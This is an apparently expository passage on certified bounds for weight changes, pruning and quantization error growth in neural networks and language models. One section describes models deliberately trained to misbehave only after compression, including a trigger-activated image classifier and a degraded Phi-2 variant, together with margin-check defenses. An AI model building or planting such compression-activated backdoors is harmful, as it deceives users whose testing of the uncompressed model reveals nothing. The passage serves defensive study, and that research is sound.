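The table compares the certified changes with those an attack made to one layer of a ten-layer network. It gives the largest change in any weight.

| Changed layer | MNIST, certified safe | MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, certified safe | CIFAR-10, attack |
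|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 0.000004 | 0.036 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 0.0007 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.15 |

In the last layer of the MNIST network, the weight change used in the attack is 9 times the certified size, and in layer 7 it is 21,000 times. Part of this gap exists because the attack must make the network misclassify chosen images without changing its answers for others, which is harder than changing one answer. But that doesn't explain why the gap grows so fast towards earlier layers. From layer 10 to layer 7, the certified size shrinks by a factor of about 4,000 and the attack size by a factor of less than 2. Weng and colleagues attribute the shrinking certificate to linear bounds that get looser with every layer, but also conclude that earlier layers are more vulnerable. The attack sizes support that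 conclusion, but they show a much smaller difference between layers than the certified sizes do.

### The smallest change that produces a chosen output

For a single layer, Evans and Tanner give a formula for the smallest weight change that produces a chosen output. Let ỹ be the output one wants for an input x, and suppose that only layer k may change. One first works backwards from ỹ to a pre-activation of layer k that leads to it. Let d be the difference between this pre-activation and the original z_k. The weight change must then satisfy U_k h_(k-1) = d, and the smallest solution is

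U_k = d h_(k-1)ᵀ / ‖h_(k-1)‖², with norm ‖d‖ / ‖h_(k-1)‖.

No matrix with a smaller norm works, because U_k multiplies the length of h_(k-1) by at most its norm. The solution has rank one, so its spectral and Frobenius norms are equal.

With several inputs, h_(k-1) becomes a matrix H with one column per input, and d becomes a matrix D. The formula is then

U_k = D H⁺,

where H⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse. To compute it, one writes H in terms of its singular values, inverts the nonzero ones and leaves the zeros as they are. Every other solution differs from D H⁺ by a matrix Q with QH = 0. Any such Q is perpendicular to D H⁺ when one writes both as long vectors, so the squared Frobenius norms add and the smallest solution has Q = 0. If no exact solution exists, for example because two inputs have the same activations but need different changes, the formula gives the closest fit.

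The columns of D are zero for inputs whose outputs should stay the same. This constraint can make the required weight change much larger. Suppose a neuron receives the activations (1, 0) for one input and (1, 0.1) for another. Raising its pre-activation by 1 for the second input takes a weight change of norm 1.0 if the pre-activation for the first input may also change. If the first must stay the same, the weight change must be (0, 10), which is ten times as large. The pseudoinverse of H is large because the two activation vectors are nearly parallel, which gives H a small singular value.

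The formula assumes that the layers after layer k are locally invertible, meaning that one can work backwards from outputs near the original to pre-activations that produce them. In a wide layer, many pre-activations lead to the same output, so the formula gives the true minimum only if one picks the pre-activation closest to the original.

A more important limitation is that the formula gives the smallest weight change that reaches one particular target output. Evans and Tanner's experiments use a target that lowers the top score by just over γ/2 and raises the runner-up by the same amount. In the last layer, no other target that changes the class needs a smaller weight change, and the minimum is γ/(√2 ‖h_(L-1)‖). In earlier layers, another target may need a much smaller one. Suppose the last layer computes the top score by multiplying one activation by 1, and the runner-up by multiplying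 another by 0.1. Moving both scores by γ/2 then takes a change of about 5γ in the pre-activations before that layer, while lowering only the top score by γ takes a change of γ. The formula therefore doesn't give a safe limit for class changes in general.

### What is left of the formula for ReLU

A plain ReLU network usually fails the invertibility condition because ReLU maps every negative pre-activation to zero. Evans and Tanner point out that the theorem still applies if the relevant pre-activations are positive both before and after the weight change, because the rectifiers then leave them unchanged. For other activation patterns, one can replace the later layers with the product of their weight matrices, masked by the current pattern, and use its pseudoinverse, but the result is reliable only if no rectifier switches on or off.

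In the example with two outputs, the first class's score exceeds the second's by exactly the second activation of layer 2. That activation is never negative, so no change in W_1 or W_2 can make the second class win. A tie takes a change in W_1 of norm 1. The linear calculation predicts a tie at norm 0.95, which is wrong because it assumes the current activation pattern, and the first neuron switches off before the change gets that large.

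Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a five-layer network that sorts points in the plane into four classes. They used leaky ReLU, which is invertible because it multiplies negative numbers by a small positive slope instead of setting them to zero. They then retrained one layer at a time to change the class assigned to one point, penalizing the size of the weight change.

| Layer | Minimum from the formula | Change with a weak penalty | Change with a strong penalty | Did the strong penalty still allow a new class? |
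|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566 | 0.043 | No |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654 | 0.126 | No |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264 | 0.130 | No |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.195 | 0.110 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.406 | 0.112 | Yes |

The class changed in every case with the weak penalty and in none with a still stronger penalty. No successful weight change was smaller than the formula's minimum, and in layers 4 and 5 the smallest successful changes exceeded that minimum by only 6 or 7 percent.

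A straight line through the margins that remained under the two stronger penalties reaches zero at 0.151 for layer 3, 0.104 for layer 4 and 0.105 for layer 5, exactly as the formula predicts. For layer 2, the line reaches zero at about 0.174, below the formula's 0.198. This is only an extrapolation, but it would not contradict the theorem, because a class can change without all four scores reaching the chosen target.

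### Changes in several layers

When several layers change together, there is no such formula. Evans and Tanner prove only that allowing more layers to change never increases the smallest total change needed to alter the decision, since one can leave the extra layers unchanged.

Finding the exact threshold is also very hard in general. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) studied whether some weight change within given limits can push a network's output into a forbidden region. He proved that answering this question is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem at least as hard as any in NP. The question remains this hard with one fixed input, without any rectifiers, and with limits that shrink as the network grows.

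The difficulty comes from multiplying unknown weights. If the input is 1, a weight a in the first layer produces the activation a, and a weight b in the next layer turns it into ab. Requiring certain outputs to equal 1 then imposes equations such as ab = 1, and enough of these can encode any polynomial system. Wurm's proof requires some weights to be shared by two connections each, as in convolutional layers. Whether the problem is equally hard without shared weights is an open question.

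Evans and Tanner therefore turn to a lower limit. Join the changes of all layers into one long vector Δθ, whose squared length is the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of the U_l. Suppose the output error is at most K ‖Δθ‖ for some Lipschitz constant K. Since a new class requires an output error of at least γ/√2, it also requires

‖Δθ‖ ≥ γ / (√2 K).

This limit applies to any architecture and any combination of layers, and it depends on K. For a change in layer k of a linear network, K is ‖W_L ⋯ W_(k+1)‖₂ ‖h_(k-1)‖. Evans and Tanner state this formula for all activation functions with Lipschitz constant 1, but for a ReLU network, K must instead use the masked products or the product of the separate norms. In their ten-layer linear network, the changes from retraining were always larger than the limit, and the two varied similarly from layer to layer.

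No single K works for all weight changes in a deep network. For example, a chain with weights w_1 and w_2 has output w_2 w_1 x, which changes with w_1 at a rate of w_2 x, and this rate grows without limit as w_2 grows. One solution is to pick a radius ρ and find a K that is valid for all weight changes shorter than ρ. Any change shorter than both ρ and γ/(√2 K) then leaves the decision unchanged.

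### Thresholds estimated at one point

For large networks, Evans and Tanner estimate K from the Jacobian of the scores with respect to the weights, computed only at the original weights. They applied this estimate to one input of a ResNet18 image classifier built to misbehave after pruning. The margin was 2.55, and the estimated K was about 564.

| Weights deleted | √2 K ‖Δθ‖ | Margin after pruning |
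|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 11% | 5.40 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 10.76 | 2.55 |
| 16% | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 72.87 | −2.83 |

The class can change only if the middle column is at least 2.55, provided K is valid. That excludes a change at 10 percent but not at 11 percent, and the class actually changed at 17 percent. (The norm printed for 11 percent, 0.0168, does not match the printed bound of 5.40, which corresponds to a norm of 0.0068.)

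The norm of the change grows quickly between 10 and 17 percent because pruning deletes the smallest weights first. The threshold corresponds to a norm of 0.0032, and the class changed between 0.073 and 0.091, or 23 to 29 times the threshold. Almost no compression of other kinds would stay within the threshold. If ResNet18's roughly 11 million weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5, rounding them to 8 bits gives a change of norm 3.8, over a thousand times the threshold.

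The main objection to this estimate is that derivatives at one point don't limit how fast the scores change elsewhere. For example, suppose one class has a constant score of 1 and the other has the score 10 · ReLU(w), with w = −0.01. The neuron is off, so all derivatives with respect to the weights are zero, and so is the estimate of K. That would imply that every weight change is safe, but raising w by 0.11 produces a tie.

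The numerical method adds a smaller error that can also make the threshold too high. It searches for the weight direction that changes the scores most, and if it stops before finding that direction, it underestimates K and so overestimates the threshold. Turning the estimate into a guarantee requires proving that K holds along the whole path from the original to the changed weights. The pruning result is consistent with the estimate, but a result on one input can't establish that the estimate is safe.

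The matrices compressed in the language model Phi-2 have a full rank of 2,560. Using a linear approximation of the later layers, Evans and Tanner estimate that one could reduce the rank to about 1,900 without changing the outputs on their validation samples. They describe the linear version as a tool for analysing sensitivity, not as a certificate. The threshold based on K is more conservative, at about 2,100. The rank that Phi-2 tolerates can also depend on how the model was trained. In a version built to misbehave after compression, reducing one matrix in every block to rank 2,000 cut the accuracy on ordinary questions from 87.5 to 55.0 percent. A control version, trained to misbehave with or without compression, kept its accuracy of 91.0 percent even at rank 1,800.

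### Models that misbehave only after compression

These thresholds matter for security because someone can build a model that behaves normally until its user compresses it. Evans and Tanner demonstrated this with an image classifier meant to assign images containing a small white square to a class of the attacker's choice. It did so for 10 percent of these images at full rank and 96 percent after they reduced the last layer's rank from 10 to 8, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 85 percent. Testing the uncompressed model would not have revealed the problem. With a valid bound, the user would know how much compression is guaranteed not to cause such a change.

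If compression affects only the last layer, one can calculate the change in the margin exactly, without a bound. Each discarded singular direction contributes the product of its singular value, its overlap with the last activations, and its overlap with the difference between the two classes. In one model, Evans and Tanner found that reducing the rank from 10 to 9 reduced an ordinary image's margin of 19.24 by 4.34. It reduced the margin of an image with the trigger, which was 8.21, by 16.74, so the predicted class changed.

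The user, however, rarely knows the trigger and so can't calculate the margin for the inputs that matter. No single threshold works for all inputs either, because inputs close to the boundary between two classes have margins close to zero. But the user can check the compressed network's own margin instead. If its margin on an input is more than √2 times a valid bound on the output error, the original network gives the same answer. The user can check each input as it arrives, without knowing the trigger, and send those that fail to the original network. With the loose bounds available for deep networks, nearly all inputs could fail.

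When the compressed weights are known, a bound can use them directly instead of covering every weight change of the same size. *SimCert* (2026) analyzes the original and compressed networks together, layer by layer, so the signals they share cancel. This tightens the bound on the difference between the two networks.

*Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) instead certifies whole families of changes, such as setting certain weights to zero, flipping their signs or reducing their size. It bounds how much all the permitted changes together can shrink the gap between the winning score and each competing score. It then uses a separate set of test inputs to bound the probability that any permitted change alters the prediction on a new input. A low probability on typical inputs protects against ordinary compression errors, but not much against a trigger that those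 inputs almost never contain.

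## How errors grow in compressed networks

The layer-by-layer bounds use the triangle inequality to add up the lengths of errors. The exact length of the sum of two errors a and b follows from

‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2⟨a, b⟩,

where ⟨a, b⟩ is the dot product, which equals ‖a‖ ‖b‖ times the cosine of the angle between a and b. The cosine is 1 if the errors are aligned, 0 if they are perpendicular and negative if they oppose each other. The triangle inequality is what remains when one assumes a cosine of 1.

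Over many layers this assumption matters a lot, because even a small cosine between new and accumulated errors has a large effect if it is consistent. Suppose 64 layers each add an error of length 1 and pass earlier errors on unchanged. If all the errors are aligned, their sum has length 64. If each is perpendicular to the sum of the earlier ones, the squared lengths add, and the total is √64 = 8. If each new error has a cosine of −0.1 with the accumulated one, the total is only about 4.4. It can never exceed 5, because at that length the negative dot-product term cancels the squared length that the new error adds. With a cosine of +0.1, the total is about 13.

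The layerwise bounds assume that errors are aligned throughout the network, because they must also hold for networks like the one with scaled identity layers, where the errors are aligned. Only measurement can show whether the errors in a compressed network are aligned.

The recent measurements are on transformers, the networks behind language models, and may not carry over to plain ReLU networks. Each transformer block adds its output to its input. The blocks also contain attention, which combines information from different positions in a text, and they usually use a smooth activation function instead of ReLU.

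### The recursion with skip connections

Let h_l now be the vector that block l passes on, so that h_l = h_(l-1) + F_l(h_(l-1)), and let F̂_l be the block with changed weights. Subtracting the original network from the changed one gives

ĥ_l − h_l = (ĥ_(l-1) − h_(l-1)) + [F̂_l(ĥ_(l-1)) − F̂_l(h_(l-1))] + [F̂_l(h_(l-1)) − F_l(h_(l-1))].

The accumulated error is the inherited error, plus the block's response to the inherited error, plus the layer error. The skip connection carries the inherited error forward unchanged.

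Xu (2026), in *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization*, turns this into a bound. If the changed block has Lipschitz constant K_l, its response is at most K_l times as long as the inherited error. With layer errors of length at most ε_l, the accumulated error e_l satisfies

e_l ≤ (1 + K_l) e_(l-1) + ε_l,

and after L blocks

e_L ≤ Σ_k (1 + K_L) ⋯ (1 + K_(k+1)) · ε_k.

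This is the earlier recursion from the split with Uh, except that 1 + K_l replaces the norm of the changed matrix. Unlike that norm, 1 + K_l is never below 1, so the bound cannot show that a block reduces the error from earlier blocks.

For example, suppose every h_l is a single number and every block adds −0.1 times its input. Each block then multiplies the inherited error by 0.9, so only 0.13 percent of an error from the first of 64 blocks reaches the output. The bound, with K_l = 0.1, instead multiplies that error by 1.1⁶³, or about 405. If every block also adds a new error of 1, the accumulated error levels off at 10, while the bound reaches about 4,450.

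Xu concludes from the theorem that later blocks amplify the errors of early ones. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it can't establish this, and Xu does not estimate K_l for any real model.

### A trained model and a random copy

Rounding may do so little harm because the rounded weights stay close to the original ones. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* on Qwen3-32B, a language model with 64 blocks. They rounded its weights to 4 bits, so that each weight is one of 15 values multiplied by a scale it shares with 15 neighbours, and did not retrain or otherwise adjust the model. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points.

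They then rounded copies of the same network with random, untrained weights. The rounding error was about 9.5 percent of a weight matrix's Frobenius norm in both the trained and random networks, but the final error was 5.5 times as long in the random copies, and 6.7 times as long relative to the length of the final vector. Closeness of the weights therefore doesn't fully explain how the errors grew. The relative figure is safer because training also changes the lengths of the vectors. For a smaller model, OLMo3-7B, the untrained version had 20.2 times the absolute error but only 3.7 times the relative error.

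To find the cause, Chen and colleagues applied the exact identity to every block. A block's update error is the change in what the block adds, and it consists of the layer error and the response to the inherited error. At each block, the squared accumulated error grows by the squared update error plus twice the dot product of the update error and the inherited error.

In the random copies, the dot-product term was at most 0.16 percent of the squared update error, so the errors were almost exactly perpendicular. The accumulated error still grew roughly as depth to the power 0.8, faster than the square root, because the update errors grew in later blocks. Based on the curve that Chen and colleagues fitted to the update errors, the total would have been nearly eight times as long if they had all pointed in the same direction. So even an untrained network is far from the worst case given by the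 triangle inequality.

In the trained model, the update errors tended to oppose the inherited error. Over blocks 1 to 48, this cancelled 50.2 percent of the squared length that the update errors would otherwise have added.

Halving the squared length of the error shortens it by only 29 percent, far short of a factor of 5.5. The larger effect is probably indirect. A smaller error in a block's input leads to a smaller error in its update, and this reduction compounds from block to block.

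An intervention by Chen and colleagues supports the view that error grows more slowly when update errors oppose the inherited error. In blocks 17 to 48, they replaced each update error with one of the same length perpendicular to the inherited error, then recomputed everything that followed. This raised the final relative error by a factor of 2.94. Instead reversing every update error that opposed the inherited one raised it by a factor of 8.41. Removing the opposition with perpendicular errors also made later update errors larger, and the term for newly added relative error grew by a factor of 4.3. In the smaller Qwen3-8B, removing the opposition over blocks 6 to 23 raised the mean squared relative error by a factor of 4.8, or about 2.2 in length.

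The factor of 2.94 is less than the factor of 6.7 that separates the trained model from the random copies. Some of the gap may have other causes, but the experiment doesn't show how much, because it left half of the blocks unchanged.

### Where the opposition comes from

Chen and colleagues separated each update error into the layer error, which comes from rounding, and the block's response to the error inherited from earlier blocks. As one would expect, the layer error was nearly perpendicular to the inherited error in every block, with an average cosine within 0.02 of zero. The response accounted for 99.9 percent of the cancellation, although the two parts were of similar length. The trained blocks therefore act on errors somewhat like the example in which each block adds −0.1 times its input.

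In about two thirds of the blocks, the update that the block adds to its input pointed, on average, along that input. The error in the update, however, pointed against the inherited error in 82.5 percent of the blocks.

The opposition develops during training. In saved versions of OLMo3-7B and two Pythia models, the cosine between inherited and update errors started near zero and became negative in most blocks. The opposition hardly depended on how the weights were rounded, and it also appeared when Chen and colleagues rounded the activations instead. Nobody knows yet why training produces it. One suggestion is that the randomness of gradient descent favours networks that correct small disturbances, but Chen and colleagues leave this open.

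These averages omit the roughly 0.28 percent of text positions where the rounded model's vectors became much longer or shorter than the original ones. Including them lowers the share of newly added relative error that the opposition cancels, averaged over several models and datasets, from 50.4 to 30.4 percent, but barely changes the average final error. The correction apparently fails at those positions, and an average is a poor measure of how bad the failures are.

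The measurements also don't guarantee how the network will respond to other weight changes, because they cover only rounding errors. Someone choosing a weight change deliberately could look for a direction in which the later blocks do not correct the error.

Slow error growth does not explain why the answers change so little, because the final error in Qwen3-32B still averaged 24.5 percent of the length of the final vector over three sets of text. Most of this error was a rotation of about 12.5 degrees, measured after the model's last normalization. The model scores each possible next token (a word or part of a word) by the dot product of the final vector with a fixed vector for that token. The angles between the final vector and these token vectors changed by only 0.16 degrees on average.

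The reduction occurs because the model's space has many dimensions, so a rotation in a random direction has a component of only about one ninetieth of its size towards any given token vector. A norm-based bound has to allow for the whole rotation pointing at a single token. The calculation by Chen and colleagues assumes a random direction, which is not guaranteed, but the predicted reduction of 90 times is close to the measured 79.

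Whether a change counts as small also depends on the measure. The most likely next token changed at 8 to 13 percent of positions. Chen and colleagues always gave both models the same preceding text, so they did not measure what happens when a model continues from its own altered output.

### New error and propagation gain

Opposition within each block suggests another way to keep accounts: measure how much each block enlarges or shrinks the error it receives. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, do this with squared relative errors. Let R_l be the squared length of the error entering block l, divided by the squared length of the original vector. They approximate its growth by

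R_(l+1) ≈ G_l R_l + Q_l.

To measure Q_l, the newly introduced error, they feed the original vectors through the rounded block. To measure G_l, the propagation gain, they feed the rounded model's vectors through the original block and compare the relative error before and after. The block amplifies the error if the gain is above 1 and reduces it if the gain is below 1. The gain applies to the squared error, so a gain of 1.1 in each of ten blocks multiplies the squared relative error by about 2.6 and the relative error itself by about 1.6.

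Unrolling the formula gives a sum of the same form as the layerwise bounds, but it uses measured gains instead of norms and adds the squares of the errors instead of their lengths. It leaves out the dot products between new and inherited errors, so it would fail if those were large. It closely reproduced the measured growth in the Qwen3 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, which fits the finding that new layer errors are nearly perpendicular to inherited ones. The omitted dot products would not include the opposition that Chen and colleagues found, because a block's response to inherited error is part of G_l.

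Zhou and colleagues compared five Qwen3 models after rounding their weights with GPTQ, which rounds one weight at a time and adjusts the others to compensate. The table shows how much of their above-chance accuracy the models kept.

| Parameters | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 70.8% | 30.6% | 6.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 80.7% | 44.2% | 3.6% |
| 4 billion | 95.4% | 72.4% | 2.5% |
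| 8 billion | 95.9% | 81.2% | 2.2% |
| 14 billion | 98.1% | 87.9% | 8.4% |

At 3 bits, the smaller models amplified errors throughout their middle layers. The larger models mostly passed errors on at the same relative size or reduced them slightly, although a few isolated layers amplified them strongly. The larger models also tended to introduce less new error. In models of every size, propagated error made up most of the total error beyond the first layers.

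The size of a new error depends on the direction of the activations as well as the size of the weight change. The same rounded weights produced larger relative layer errors on mathematical problems than on encyclopedia text, mainly because the activations for the mathematical problems lay more along the directions that rounding had disturbed.

A gain below 1 can mean that a block shrinks the error, or that it lengthens the original vector, which makes the same error relatively smaller. The gains are also ratios of total energy, which a few channels with very large values can dominate. Zhou and colleagues used a total of this kind, summed over all layers, to predict which model size would keep more of its accuracy. Its predictions were right in 47.7 percent of comparisons, no better than chance, while measures based on typical channels were right in 88 to 89 percent. By those measures, the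 larger models also accumulate less error, so the conclusion doesn't rest on the gains alone. But Zhou and colleagues did not experimentally change the gains, so the link between amplification and lost accuracy is a correlation.

### Correcting a layer for the error it inherits

One can choose each layer's new weights to offset errors inherited from earlier layers, instead of relying on the network to reduce them. Let W be a layer's original weights, X the matrix of its original inputs on some calibration text, and X̂ the inputs it receives after the earlier layers are rounded. Most methods choose the rounded weights Ŵ so that ŴX̂ is close to WX̂. This keeps the effect of rounding this layer small, but does not correct the error already in X̂. One can instead choose Ŵ so that ŴX̂ is close to WX, the layer's output in the original network. Net-Trim's cascade version used a similar idea for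 pruning.

*Provable Post-Training Quantization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the first quantitative error bounds for OPTQ, also called GPTQ, and the newer Qronos. OPTQ usually compares ŴX̂ with WX̂, and Qronos compares ŴX̂ with WX. Finding the best rounded weights is NP-hard for both objectives, so both methods approximate the solution one weight at a time.

The bounds for OPTQ limit how much a single layer's output can change on the calibration data. They hold for ordinary rounding and don't assume that the data or weights are random. They depend on the layer's width, how close the calibration inputs are to being redundant, and a constant that OPTQ adds to keep its calculations stable. They also justify the common practice of rounding the weights on the largest inputs first. For a version of OPTQ with random rounding, Zhang and colleagues bound the largest single entry of the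 error. This bound is more useful when a later step depends on the order of the output's entries, because an error that is small on average can still be large enough in one entry to change that order.

An OPTQ-style bound limits one term in the layerwise sum but does not change the amplification factors. Qronos tries to minimize an error that already includes what each layer inherits from earlier layers, so at the last layer that error is the output error on the calibration data. A bound on it needs no further amplification factor, but it must include the part of the original output that no weights could recover from the altered inputs.

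Neither result settles whether correcting for inherited error makes the whole network more accurate. Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, studies that question. Before rounding, the weights that best reproduce WX from X̂ are

W + W(X − X̂)X̂ᵀ(X̂X̂ᵀ)⁻¹,

provided the inverse exists. One can also apply only a fraction α of the correction, between 0 and 1. Quantization Error Propagation, a method that Arai and Ichikawa published in 2025, uses α = 1/2 by default.

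The simplest case has two layers with one weight each. Both weights and the input are 1, so the correct output is 1. Suppose rounding raises or lowers each weight by 0.1. If the first weight becomes 1.1, full compensation lowers the second weight's target from 1 to 1/1.1, about 0.909, before that weight is rounded. The table shows the output error for every combination.

| First rounding error | Second rounding error | Output error without compensation | Output error with compensation |
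|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

Compensation removes the first error and leaves the second. This reduces the total error when the two would have added up, but increases it when they would have cancelled. If all four combinations are equally likely, compensation lowers the root-mean-square error from 0.142 to 0.100.

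The identity from the start of this section gives the general condition for one layer. Let a be the part of the inherited error that the correction can remove, and b the error from rounding this layer. Full compensation replaces a + b with b, so it does harm exactly when a + b is shorter than b. For a strength α above 0, compensation does no harm as long as

−2⟨a, b⟩ ≤ (2 − α) ‖a‖².

The paper on Quantization Error Propagation states as a theorem that compensation never increases a certain upper bound on the output error, whatever the rounding errors are, and presents this as a guarantee for the output itself. Guo refutes both the theorem and the guarantee with the first row of the table. The proof wrongly assumes that shortening one of two vectors also shortens their difference, which fails when the two nearly cancel.

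### When compensation helps and when it fails

Guo proves that, in networks without rectifiers, compensation never increases the mean squared output error on the calibration data, at any depth, if three conditions hold. The strengths must be fixed in advance, each rounding error must average zero whatever happened in earlier layers, and its variance must follow the same rule with and without compensation. Subtractive dither, which adds a random offset to each weight before rounding and subtracts it afterwards, meets the two conditions on rounding error when the grid is unlimited. Besides removing inherited error, compensation keeps the activations smaller on average, so later rounding errors are multiplied by smaller values.

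In one family of random linear networks with L layers and very fine rounding, full compensation divides the mean squared error by about L. For 64 layers, this makes the typical error about 8 times smaller. As with the 64 perpendicular errors, this happens because compensation leaves only the last error, whereas all of them would otherwise contribute to the total.

The result fails with ReLU, even with dither. In Guo's first example, a neuron has a pre-activation of −0.25, so it is off, but rounding noise sometimes switches it on. Without compensation, an unusually large activation from the previous layer increases this noise but also lowers the pre-activation further below zero. Compensation removes that downward shift but not the noise. With compensation, the neuron switches on less often, but its activation is larger when it does, and the mean squared error rises from 0.0056 to 0.0082.

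Compensation can also do harm when no neuron switches. A neuron's error has no effect on samples for which the neuron is off. But the correction fits one set of weights to all samples, so it can reduce the error on those samples by increasing it on a sample for which the neuron is on. Guo proves a bound on this damage when no neuron switches. The damage disappears if the fit does not mix samples with different activation patterns, but this is hard to satisfy when there are many patterns.

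When weights are rounded to a fixed set of values, adjusting each layer to compensate for earlier rounding can increase the output error, even if ReLU has no effect. Suppose three layers have weights 1.4, 2 and 0.72, the input is 1, and the allowed values are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The correct output is 2.016. Plain rounding gives the weights 1, 2 and 1 and an output of 2. With compensation, the first weight becomes 1, so the target for the second rises to 2.8, which rounds to 3. The target for the third is then 0.672, which rounds to 1, and the output is 3. Each choice is the best available for its own layer, yet the error is 0.984, compared with 0.016 for plain rounding. If the third weight is 1.1 instead, the correct output is 3.08 and compensation is far better, giving 3 while plain rounding gives 2.

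### Tests on language models

The failure through cancellation seems to be rare in practice. Guo measured −⟨a, b⟩/‖a‖² in two small language models, with 135 and 160 million parameters, using compensation at half strength. At that strength, compensation does harm if the ratio exceeds 0.75, and the ratio never exceeded 0.07. With ordinary rounding, compensation did not increase the error of any weight matrix on the text used to compute the correction.

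On new text, however, the same corrections increased the error of some matrices. In the larger of the two models, this happened to 11 or 12 of the 48 matrices, depending on the text. In the smaller model, it happened to 19 of 210 matrices on encyclopedia text and to none on a novel.

Guo also rounded the weights of two 8-billion-parameter models to 4 bits and measured their perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. On encyclopedia text, half-strength compensation lowered average perplexity from 12.64 to 12.32 for Qwen3-8B and from 8.26 to 8.03 for Llama-3-8B. Perplexity fell in all twelve combinations of model, test text and calibration sample. These models don't meet the conditions of the theorems, so the results are separate evidence that compensation is useful.

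Arai and Ichikawa's own results, which Guo summarizes, are similar. Their method improved perplexity in 53 of 60 comparisons. The seven exceptions were all at 2 bits, where perplexity was above 1,000 with or without it. Partial compensation sometimes worked better than full compensation. For Llama-2-7B at 3 bits, perplexity was 10.88 without compensation, 7.90 at half strength and 8.17 at full strength. They attribute the worse result at full strength to overfitting the calibration text.

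Choosing the strength separately for each part of the network proved unreliable for a similar reason. One of Guo's rules picked whichever strength gave the whole network the lowest loss on a selection text. Another used only the output error of the part being adjusted. For Llama-3-8B, with 4,096 tokens of selection text, the first rule gave a loss per token 0.021 lower than the second on that text. On new text, its loss was 0.007 higher for encyclopedia articles and 0.075 higher for a novel. More selection text reduced the difference on the novel to 0.030.
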